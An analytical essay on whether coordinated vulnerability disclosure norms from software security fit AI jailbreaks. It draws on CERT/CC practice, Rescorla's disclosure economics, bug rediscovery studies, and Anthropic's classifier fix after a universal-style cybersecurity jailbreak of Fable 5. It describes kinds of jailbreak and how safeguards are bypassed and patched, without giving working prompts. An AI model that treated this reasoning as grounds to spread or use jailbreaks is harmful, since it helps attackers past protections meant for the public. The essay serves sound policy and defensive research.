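# Coordinated disclosure of AI jailbreaks when new ones can always be found

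## What coordinated disclosure assumes, and how jailbreaks differ from software bugs

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a security flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, keeps it quiet for an agreed period, and then publishes it. Software companies and the researchers who test their products arrived at this practice after years of dispute, and it is now normal procedure. Some researchers who test AI models want the same arrangement for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and obtain help it was trained to refuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon.

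A proper patch removes a software bug, but a developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave many others open. If an attacker can get a new one the same afternoon, it is unclear what the private report, the waiting and the fix in coordinated disclosure have achieved.

### The procedure for software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has received reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into six phases. First, someone discovers a flaw. They report it to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is, then develops and tests a fix, usually a patch. The vendor and finder then tell the public about the flaw and the fix. Finally, everyone who runs the software has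 to install the patch. The embargo is the period between the report and the public announcement. Users install the patch after the embargo ends, so most of them can remain exposed for months even if the vendor does everything right.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the finder and vendor cannot manage alone, because the vendor never answers, the two are in dispute, or the same flaw affects many companies' products. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff try to verify the report and may decline it if the flaw is minor or they lack the time. Otherwise, they contact the vendor and start planning to publish 45 days later. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, publication goes ahead whether or not a patch exists. Active attacks can shorten the period, and a flaw that requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system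 can lengthen it. CERT/CC justifies publishing unpatched flaws on the grounds that finders with no responsible outlet tend to go public by themselves to pressure the vendor to act.

CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule on a security mailing list that October. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected. He told Government Technology that keeping a flaw secret for 45 days helps attackers, since "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

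The AI developer Anthropic now uses its Claude models to find bugs in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), last updated in March, gives a maintainer 90 days before the details become public, or until a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer close to a fix at day 90 can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target drops to 7 days, with a possible extension of 7 more. If the maintainer hasn't responded after 30 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator, but the original deadline still applies. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally withholds the full technical details for another 45 days so that users have time to install it. The policy covers software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks of Claude itself.

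### Full disclosure and permanent secrecy

Coordinated disclosure sits between two older positions, and both had serious people behind them.

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw at once, typically with working attack code. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier defended it by arguing that vendors have little reason to spend money on flaws that mostly hurt users. By his account, vendors ignored private reports, sometimes threatened researchers with legal action, and dismissed flaws announced without details as "theoretical", but started patching when researchers published everything. He also supported giving vendors a head start, but only while the threat of full disclosure remained. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, full disclosure also lets other researchers reproduce a flaw and confirm that it is real.

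Scott Culp ran Microsoft's security response centre during a bad year for computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that the year's big worms had all exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some used the same file names and identical code. He argued that administrators need the patch but not the instructions. He wanted vendors and finders to announce the flaw and the fix but never publish instructions for exploiting it.

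Permanent secrecy appeals to vendors who worry about trade secrets or bad press, and to some finders who hope that attackers will never find the flaw. CERT/CC notes that there is hardly any data on how well this works, because the flaws stay hidden.

People now complain that new jailbreaks can always be found, and Marcus Ranum, who built early firewalls, made the same complaint about flaws in ordinary software. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, Ranum (2007) looked back on ten years of public bug announcements and asked whether anyone was safer. He conceded that Microsoft, Oracle and others had spent huge sums on security, so publicity may well have influenced vendors. But the rate of new flaws looked to him like "pretty much a constant", though he offered no count to support this. The case for publicity also lacked evidence. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found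 no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software.

### What has to be true for an embargo to help

During an embargo, users are exposed to a flaw they don't know about. The embargo is justified only if a fix exists or soon will, the fix removes something attackers would otherwise have used, and no attacker learns of the flaw in the meantime.

People in software security mostly assume that a bug can be fixed. That is reasonable, because a bug is a mistake in a program and programmers can correct mistakes. Getting people to install the fix is harder. The patches that would have stopped the worms Culp described had been available for as long as a year, but few people had installed them.

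People rarely spell out the assumption that a fix deprives attackers of something. Schneier does so in another essay, *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, writing that a disclosed flaw mostly gets patched and that "a patched vulnerability makes us all more secure". This is plainly right for a product with a handful of serious flaws, but if a product has thousands and attackers can switch to another with no extra effort, a patch only slightly inconveniences them. One answer is to get more than one repair out of each report. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners tell developers to fix the reported flaw and then look for others of the same class.

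Coordinated disclosure assumes that everyone told about a flaw under embargo will keep it secret, which becomes less likely as more parties are told. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* supposes that each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. If the parties act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* parties leaks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 parties, 10% for 100, and 63% for 1,000. A thousand parties is realistic, since CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the 2021 Log4j flaw. At the same odds, the chance of a leak among that many vendors would be about 81%.

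Even if a flaw is kept secret, somebody else may find it. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* collects estimates of how often this happens, ranging from about 2% of the flaws in one set of Chrome bugs to 22% a year for Android. It also describes how rediscovery cut short the embargo on Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon had each found it at around the same time. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak and disclosed the flaw early, before everyone had a fix ready. The usual advice is therefore to keep embargoes short.

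### What a jailbreak is, and what counts as fixing one

A jailbreak attacks the safeguards around a model's abilities. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and may add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block the ones they flag as harmful.

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they let an attacker obtain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them by what gets through. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and a minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help, so the attacker has to start over for the next task. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of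 the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI use the term in much the same way, for a jailbreak that works consistently over a wide variety of harmful queries.

"Fix" can also mean very different things. The shallowest fix is to block a single prompt, but an attacker may get around that by rewording it. A developer can go further and retrain a classifier against a whole technique family, meaning jailbreaks that share one underlying idea. Or it can change the model, by training it to refuse more reliably or by removing the dangerous ability, but this is slower and the model may lose useful abilities too.

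Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, is an example of the middle option. Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it reports blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other kinds of jailbreak. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging than before.

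Jailbreaks differ from software bugs mainly in what a fix takes away from legitimate users. A software patch corrects an error, and those users normally lose nothing they wanted. Fable 5 had no comparable error to correct, because honest programmers also want a model that can spot weaknesses in code. Adjusting the classifier only changes which requests it blocks, and if it blocks too many, the model becomes useless for security work. Anthropic notes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. In a July 2026 post on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic also allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term remedy because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model.

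Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block an entire class from a few examples. The two sides may be talking about different tasks. Anthropic blocked a reported technique in less than three weeks, but nobody has shown how to remove the underlying weakness.

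Where the model runs matters at least as much. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once. The developer can deploy a fix almost as soon as it is built, and users don't need anything like the 45 days that Anthropic allows for installing patches. People tend to overlook this advantage over ordinary software when they discuss how hopeless jailbreaks are.

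The developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run their own copy. The developer can release a safer version later, but the existing copies don't change, and whoever runs one can leave off any separate classifier. Old software also stays in use on unpatched machines, but the owner of an unpatched server is a likely victim and so has a reason to update it, whereas someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has a reason to keep the old version. The first assumption therefore fails for downloaded copies, and an embargo can at most protect the next release.

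### Two meanings of "never depletes"

Developers of hosted models can usually fix a jailbreak, so the argument is mostly about whether the fix deprives attackers of anything. Doubters say the supply of jailbreaks never runs out. This can mean that the number of jailbreaks is unlimited, or that finding the next one never gets harder, however many the developer has fixed. The case against disclosure depends on the second claim.

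Flaws can become harder to find even when the supply is unlimited. There are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, but finding one larger than the current record takes an enormous amount of computing. A finite supply can also be so large that fixes barely slow an attacker. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, all equally easy to find, and the developer fixes *k* of them. The expected time to find the next one grows by a factor of *N*/(*N* − *k*). If there are 20 flaws, ten fixes double the expected search time, but if there are 10,000, the same ten fixes increase it by only about 0.1%.

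A fix is better judged by how much it raises the skill, time and money needed to find the next working jailbreak than by counting jailbreaks. Counts are unreliable because people can reword one working prompt in endless ways, and a classifier that recognises the idea behind it may block nearly all of those versions at once.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepts that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company's stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to keep jailbreaks that are easier to produce narrow. It concedes that there will always be more jailbreaks but is betting that they will get harder to find. These are separate claims, and the second needs to be tested by measuring whether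 each fix makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

A post to the Dailydave security mailing list, *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, distinguishes targets where flaws are sparse from targets where they are dense. Its author warns that spreading the tools and knowledge for finding flaws in a dense target helps attackers, because the defenders will "likely never reach the bottom of the bin". Further disclosures do little for such a target, and the author would put the effort into redesigning the system.

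## When disclosure pays: the economic models

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), Eric Rescorla worked out when disclosing a flaw does more good than saying nothing. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found that particular flaw themselves. The paper is about ordinary software, but the same calculation works for jailbreaks with different numbers.

### Rescorla's calculation

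Rescorla compares two histories of one flaw. In the first, a researcher with no wish to exploit the flaw reports it to the vendor, who announces it and releases a patch on the same day. Attackers read the announcement and attack machines that haven't been patched yet. Call the damage from those break-ins *P*, for public exploitation. In the second history, an attacker finds the flaw first and quietly exploits it with a few associates, causing damage *Q*. Eventually somebody notices, perhaps the operator of a compromised machine, and tells the vendor. The vendor then announces the flaw and releases a patch, public exploitation follows, and the total damage is *Q* + *P*.

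It is plainly better for a researcher to find a flaw than for an attacker to. But a researcher who already has one faces a different choice, because silence leads to the second history only if an attacker finds the same flaw. If *r* is the chance of that rediscovery, the costs are:

| | Nobody rediscovers the flaw (1 − *r*) | An attacker rediscovers it (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher discloses | *P* | *P* |
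| Researcher stays silent | 0 | *Q* + *P* |

Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if *r* × (*Q* + *P*) > *P*, so quiet exploitation must cost more than (1 − *r*)/*r* times as much as public exploitation. If the chance of rediscovery is 50%, that multiple is 1. It is about 3.5 at 22%, the highest rediscovery estimate that CERT/CC collected, and 49 at 2%, the lowest. Rescorla expected quiet exploitation to cost less than public exploitation, because only a few attackers take part and heavy use would reveal the flaw.

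The value of *r* depends on the size of the pool. Rescorla assumes that people find flaws in random order, so the chance of rediscovering a given flaw is at most the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. If a program has 10,000 flaws and people find 100 of them, that share is 1%. If the supply is effectively infinite, *r* is close to zero and disclosure always does harm, because it gives attackers a flaw they would never have found and the fix removes nothing they would have used. Rescorla admits that *r* can't really be zero, because people do sometimes rediscover flaws. He thinks it more likely that people repeatedly find a few obvious flaws while the large pool of other flaws hardly shrinks.

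Disclosure doesn't do much better if the pool drains slowly. If attackers eventually find every flaw, *r* = 1 and the inequality favours disclosure, but it ignores time. Silence postpones the break-ins, and economists count a cost several years away as smaller than the same cost today. If rediscovery takes *T* years on average and the discount rate is *d*, the delay shrinks the expected cost to roughly 1/(1 + *dT*) of its full size. Rescorla estimated an average wait of about four years from his bug data, which makes the fraction 0.89 at a 3% discount rate and 0.66 at 12%. For immediate disclosure to be the better choice, discovery by an attacker would therefore have to cost 12% more than discovery by a researcher at the lower rate, or 52% more at the higher one. Rescorla doubted that the gap was so large, because most of the damage came after the announcement, while people were slow to patch.

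Rescorla chose most of his assumptions to favour disclosure, such as that only attackers rediscover flaws. He acknowledged that another assumption, that flaws are found in random order, works against it. He also excluded flaws that attackers are already known to be using, since disclosing those has an immediate benefit.

### The 2004 debate

Rescorla announced the paper on the Bugtraq mailing list in January 2004 and on the Cryptography list in June. Ben Laurie questioned why an endless supply of bugs would make fixing one pointless, since an attacker would still have to find another before breaking in again. Rescorla answered that a bug known only to a well-meaning researcher causes no break-ins. Laurie is right about bugs that attackers already have, and Rescorla is right about bugs they would never have found.

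Much of the argument was over whether people find the same bugs. Thor Lancelot Simon had often spotted a bug, put off reporting or fixing it, and then seen somebody else find it days or months later, and sometimes exploit it. He thought this was to be expected of people with similar training. Another contributor cited an experiment in which separate teams programmed the same task and often made mistakes in the same places. Cramer (2004), in *Paper announcement* on Bugtraq, added that discoveries come in clusters. When researchers recognise a new type of flaw, everybody searches old software for it, as had just happened with cross-site scripting, a way of planting hostile code in web pages.

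Rescorla replied that bugs any competent reader would spot survive for years in popular programs. He inferred that hardly anybody reads that code carefully, so two people will seldom be looking at the same part of it. In another exchange, he asked how anyone could know that there weren't five times as many similar bugs still in the code. Simon answered that interest moves in waves. He said an idea about where to look spreads slowly among experts and then quickly, so people who have the idea early should fix the bug and publish before many others start looking. Rescorla still thought people find bugs in a mostly random order, though he called this an empirical question. Simon's waves seem at least as plausible for jailbreaks, since anyone who hears of a new idea can try it by typing a prompt, but Simon's only evidence was his own experience.

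Rick Wash pointed out that quick rediscovery doesn't by itself justify searching for bugs. If attackers will soon find a bug, use it briefly and reveal it, researchers who spend months looking for it prevent only that brief period of use. He understood Rescorla to oppose searching for bugs but favour disclosing those that attackers were already using. Arnold Reinhold worried more about organised criminals and hostile governments, which he thought were probably stockpiling flaws. Rescorla replied that fixing bugs helps against these groups only if researchers find the same bugs they have.

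Birger Toedtmann argued that a worm using an unknown flaw, with no patch or workaround, could do far more damage than the small group of quiet attackers Rescorla considered. Rescorla replied that people patch so slowly that a worm released five days after the announcement would do almost as much damage, and that every major worm until then had used a known flaw. That was a good answer in 2004, but it doesn't carry over to a hosted AI model, which has no unpatched copies left to attack five days after a fix.

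Ariel Waissbein argued that the benefit comes later, when the security community studies reported bugs and finds general solutions. Rescorla accepted this for new classes of bug but not for "the 513th buffer overflow", another instance of an old and familiar kind of memory error. A jailbreak report that reveals a new family of techniques is therefore worth more than another example of a known one, even if both prompts work equally well.

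Other contributors questioned how the pool of bugs changes over time. Steven Bellovin quoted Fred Brooks's estimate that fixing a defect has a 20–50% chance of introducing another, so each repair removes only about 0.5 to 0.8 defects on average. Friedrichs (2004), in *Paper announcement*, thought the calibre of the bugs being found had risen substantially. If so, the number found could hold steady even though each one takes more skill to find. Whelan compared Rescorla to a man in a leaking boat who bails, sees that the water level hasn't dropped, and decides to trim the sails instead.

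### What attackers would learn anyway

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) asked how the computer expert's motto, "there is no security through obscurity," and the military's, "loose lips sink ships," could both be right. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes his model, which rates a handful of factors only as high or low. One factor, *L*, is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

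Attackers can find flaws in open-source software without disclosure, and publicity brings in programmers who fix them. An army, by contrast, gains little from outside advice on where to lay its mines. Jailbreaking a hosted model is closer to the open-source case, at least on *L*, because attackers see at once whether a prompt worked and can try another. Secrecy about weak points therefore protects the model's safeguards less than it protects a minefield.

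Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to Swire's conclusion that physical and computer security don't necessarily differ. He wrote that you know if somebody has stolen your chair but may not know if somebody has hacked you. Similarly, a developer may not notice a successful jailbreak, which is one reason a report can be valuable.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) drew on Swire to develop a framework for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote soon after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI described the delay as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and its critics also borrowed their arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were too quick to apply ideas from software security to AI.

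Shevlane and Dafoe judge how much a publication helps attackers by whether they would have got the knowledge without it, and whether they can understand and use it. They judge how much it helps defenders by whether it tells them anything new, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. By these criteria, disclosure works well for software because patches are quick to write and easy to distribute. They contrast software with master-keyed locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which people find useful.

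They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Much of their reasoning concerns harms such as faked voices, which exploit people's trust in a familiar voice, something nobody can patch, so their conclusion doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. A fix to a hosted model spreads even more easily than a software patch, but removing the underlying weakness may mean giving up a useful ability, as it does with master keys.

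Some researchers excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. A jailbreaker who says that one more prompt makes no difference is making a similar excuse, and if a thousand people act on it, their combined effect could be large.

### Sparse or dense

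The question in Rescorla's model, how many flaws there are compared with how many people find, came up again in 2014, when the security researcher Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy all the vulnerabilities on the market and have them fixed. This works only if there aren't too many. Geer believed that vulnerabilities were "scarce enough", as quoted in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), but that paper concludes that there are always more to find in any modern software.

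*Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2014) discusses whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) should report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, so the Americans and the Chinese would mostly find different ones, and fixing the ones the Americans found wouldn't make it appreciably harder for criminals to find another. The NSA's own rule was to hold back only flaws that "nobody but us" could find. In Rescorla's terms, this means keeping a flaw secret when *r* is close to zero. Schneier remarked that many people in security don't know how to make that judgement.

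Schneier still favored disclosure, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Two people are likely to find the same easy flaw, as happened with Heartbleed, and tools that remove a whole class of flaws can eliminate many easy ones at once. His argument does not rely on the assumption in Rescorla's model that counted most against disclosure, which is that flaws are found in random order.

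Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) gave another answer. Flaws are sparse in a heavily searched program such as Chrome, so fixing them there works, but there is a huge amount of other code and people keep writing more. A safeguard that hundreds of people attack every day might become like Chrome if the developer kept it long enough. But AI developers release new models every few months, and each one may have new weaknesses.

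Geer (2019) reported Aitel's view that the scarce resource is people who can turn a vulnerability into a weapon. If so, the number of flaws matters less than how much skilled work each attack takes. In *The Knowing Machine*, the security company Empirical Security claims that AI models have settled that vulnerabilities are "dense" by finding thousands of new exploitable flaws in heavily audited code. Those finds are good evidence that audits had missed a lot, but they don't show whether the next thousand will be as easy to find once developers have fixed these.

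### An illustrative calculation

The figures here illustrate Laurie's point that an attacker must still find the next bug. They aren't measurements of any real model.

Suppose one in 100 attempts to jailbreak a model succeeds, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. Suppose also that 60% of the successes come from one family of techniques, and that prompts in every family can be reworded endlessly.

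A researcher reports a prompt that accounts for one in 10,000 successful attacks, and the developer blocks only that prompt. If the success rate was 1%, it falls to 0.9999%, and the expected number of attempts needed for a success rises from 100 to 100.01. Blocking a thousand different prompts, each as common as the first, would raise that number only to about 111.

If the developer uses the report to block the whole family, 40% of the old successes remain. The success rate falls to 0.4%, so the attacker needs 250 attempts on average, two and a half times as many as before. The attacker can still find unlimited jailbreaks, because the other families are inexhaustible too. In general, blocking a share *s* of successes multiplies the expected number of attempts by 1/(1 − *s*), so blocking 90% multiplies it by ten and blocking 99% by a hundred.

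Extra attempts also give a developer more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance that the developer notices and permanently bans the attacker. Before the fix, the attacker succeeds before being banned half the time. After the fix, that chance falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 29%.

### Substitution on both sides

Substitution, an attacker's switch to another jailbreak, weakens both the case for fixing jailbreaks and the case against publishing them. Publishing a jailbreak saves an attacker only an afternoon if they could have obtained another in that time.

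Rescorla's no-depletion case accounts for only half of this. He counts every break-in that uses a published flaw as additional, although some of those attackers would otherwise have got in another way. His estimate of the harm from disclosure is therefore an upper limit, and the more easily attackers can switch methods, the more it overstates the harm.

In the illustrative calculation, suppose an attacker gives up once the search costs more than the result is worth. Blocking the family then stops only those who would have made 100 attempts but won't make 250. Publishing a prompt that still works adds only those who would have made one attempt but not 100. If an attempt costs a cent, the search costs $1 before the fix and $2.50 after it. The extra $1.50 will deter very few serious criminals, and hardly any were held back by the $1 that publication would save them. When a pool is both dense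 and cheap to search, neither a fix nor publication makes much difference.

Jailbreaks can be plentiful and still hard to find, though. Suppose there are thousands, but each takes a skilled person three weeks to find. Fixing one then hardly changes an attacker's prospects, while publishing one saves the attacker three weeks. This is the worst case for publishing, and the one Rescorla's model describes. So the abundance of other jailbreaks can excuse publishing a working method only if the people who would misuse them can also get them easily.

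Even in a dense pool, several things can change the balance, including Schneier's point about easy and hard flaws. The figure of 250 attempts holds only if attackers keep trying the blocked family. If they switch to other jailbreaks, the result depends on how much easier that family was than the rest. If it produced 60% of successes from 30% of attempts, the other 70 attempts in every 100 produced 0.4 successes, so an attacker who concentrates on those needs 175 attempts per success on average. If it took 60% of attempts to produce 60% of successes, it was no easier than the others, and blocking it returns the average to 100 once attackers switch. A fix therefore has a lasting effect only when it removes jailbreaks that are easier than the alternatives. Other people are also most likely to rediscover those jailbreaks, so reporting them makes the most sense.

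Unskilled attackers undermine it in a different way, because they copy jailbreaks and don't search for them. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. If the publication includes something ready to run, the zone extends to people with almost no skill, who had no jailbreak before. The jailbreak may still not be enough to do harm, since turning an AI model's answer into a working weapon takes skills and materials that no prompt supplies. But when copiers are the main worry, publishing before a fix is much worse than publishing after it, because a fix that blocks the published prompt leaves them with none.

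Fast central fixes change Rescorla's calculation more than anything else. *P* was large in 2004 because people left their machines unpatched, and Rescorla wrote that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive. In a footnote, he also allowed that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them. He doubted that the flaws would stay secret, because there were persistent rumours that attackers reverse-engineered patches to find what they fixed. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to send out a patch, so attackers may notice that a prompt has stopped working, but they have no copy of the new classifier to reverse-engineer.

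A private report about a hosted model therefore replaces the certain cost *P* with a chance *l* that somebody leaks the jailbreak before the fix, and adds the cost *F* of the fix itself, including any harmless requests the new classifier blocks. If the fix works, reporting is worthwhile when *r* × (*Q* + *P*) > *l* × *P* + *F*, with *Q* and *P* reduced on both sides for attackers who would have switched anyway. If few people know about the jailbreak, *l* can be very small, and even a modest chance of rediscovery may then be enough. *F* can still outweigh the benefit of a fix that blocks a lot of legitimate work. Later publication adds some risk, mainly through rival models where the jailbreak still works and open-weight copies that nobody can update.

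A report can also be useful when it leads to no fix. Gaynor argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that the point of looking for bugs in finished software is to expose gaps in the tools and designs that let them through. Similarly, a universal jailbreak that took little effort to find shows a developer that its safeguards are weaker than it believed. Even if new jailbreaks can always be found, the developer could respond by watching accounts more closely, limiting who can use the model or delaying the next release.

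The value of that information depends on what the developer already knew. Shevlane and Dafoe note that warning defenders is redundant if they already know about the problem, and the hundredth report of a familiar family of jailbreaks will rarely change a decision. A private report also leaves customers, governments and rival developers uninformed. They can learn from a public notice how far a jailbreak reached and how much effort it took, and they don't need the prompt for most of their decisions.

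## Do software bugs run out? The measurements

People who say that disclosure works for software but not for jailbreaks usually assume that software bugs run out. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some counted how many flaws people found in the same software as it aged, since the count should fall if the flaws are running out. Others measured how often two people find the same flaw, which should happen often if there are few flaws to find and rarely if there are many.

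### Discovery rates over time

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla used a May 2003 copy of ICAT, a public index of software flaws run by the US standards agency NIST. Companies kept releasing new programs, so a count of flaws per year would have shown little. He instead followed four releases (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and counted the flaws reported in each quarter after release. None showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they first appeared in released software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

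Finally, he pooled all 1,391 flaws, knowing that this would exaggerate any decline, because a program released near the end of his records couldn't yet have any old flaws. Even then, the fitted curve implied that it would take nearly three years to find half the flaws. (The paper gives this half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, but its fitted constant of 48.6 months gives 2.8 years.) If severe flaws ran out at all, they did so slightly more slowly than the rest.

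Rescorla concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. FreeBSD 4.0 had only 39 flaws in about three years, or roughly three a quarter, and a real decline could easily go undetected in numbers that small.

Ozment and Schechter tried again with better records in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if even this system showed no improvement, less careful ones presumably wouldn't either. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years from May 1998, and searched old versions of the source code to find when each was introduced.

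Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the version the study started from. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted acceptably estimated that 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities had been found by the end. It also implied that the expected wait for the next one had risen from about 20 days to about 42. The old vulnerabilities were running out, but slowly, since half of them took at least 2.6 years to find.

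Ozment and Schechter criticised ICAT for sometimes leaving out older versions that a flaw affected. Rescorla knew about this, but argued that the omissions make flaws look younger and depletion look faster, so they wouldn't explain why he found no depletion. His records for Windows NT and Solaris also covered almost as long a period as the OpenBSD study. OpenBSD may be different because its developers searched hard for flaws in code that mostly stayed the same. At least 61% of the code in the last version studied hadn't changed since the first.

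The developers also kept adding code, which brought new vulnerabilities. In the first seven of the study's half-year release periods, 73 vulnerabilities were found, 55 of them in the old code. In the last seven, 60 were found, 29 of them in the old code. Finds in the old code fell by 47%, but the total fell by only 18%. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They found that both became more secure with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

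All these counts also depend on how hard people were looking. If researchers lose interest in an old program, reports fall even though the flaws are still there. If more researchers join in, or their tools improve, reports can hold steady even as each flaw gets harder to find. Neither Ozment and Schechter nor Rescorla could adjust for effort and skill, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or for how long.

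Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied security fixes at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and in the web server Tomcat. The number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Perhaps more people got more done, or the projects needed more people because there were more flaws. Either way, a steady count of fixes doesn't show that the next flaw is as easy to find as the last.

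### How often two people find the same flaw

Measuring rediscovery avoids some of these problems, but it works best with access to flaws that somebody has kept secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research organisation RAND, used a collection of such flaws. Between 2002 and 2016, a private group that the study calls BUSBY had built up more than 200 exploits, which are programs that attack a particular flaw. None of the flaws had a public patch when the group found them.

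Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws had since become public. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the stock in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted about 18 months or less. The Intercept (2017) reported that software upgrades made some of those obsolete, so the lifetimes don't measure rediscovery alone. Severe vulnerabilities were no more likely to get a quick fix than minor ones.

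The overlap could be small because flaws are dense or because they are very hard to find, and Ablon and Bogart note that both could be true. A small overlap therefore doesn't show that an attacker who loses one flaw to a patch can easily replace it.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery. It examined 2,679 vulnerability records from four software projects, nearly all for high- or critical-severity flaws, and counted those that at least two different parties had reported. These made up 12.7% of the records overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure comes from only two duplicates among 57 records, and the project's records credit just one of Heartbleed's two finders.

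According to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, the first version of the paper put the rate at 15–20%. Herr and colleagues lowered it after learning that Chrome's bug tracker marked some reports as duplicates when the same person, or Google's own testing software, had filed both.

The two 2017 studies measured different things:

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
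|---|---|---|
| Flaws sampled | Those a private group kept secret for its exploits | Serious ones that people reported to developers |
| Years covered | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| Time allowed for a second find | 90 days, one year or 14 years | From the first report until the flaw or its patch became public |
| What counted as the same flaw | An outsider disclosed the flaw publicly | A different party reported it, or the developer merged two parties' reports |
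| Share found again | 0.87%, 5.76% or 40% | 12.7% |

Differences in the time allowed for rediscovery can't explain why Herr and colleagues found a higher rate, because the gap is even wider over short periods. Within a month of the first report, another party had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android ones. Outsiders found only 0.87% of the flaws in the private stock in 90 days.

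The choice of sample probably explains more. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who develop private exploits look for different flaws from people who report them, and search in different ways. Some analyse the software by hand, while others rely on fuzzing, in which a program feeds junk input to software until it crashes. People who report flaws to the same developer often use similar tools, and Herr and colleagues also counted Google's own fuzzing system as a finder. As a private stock ages, the flaws left in it may also be harder to rediscover, because they are the ones nobody else has disclosed.

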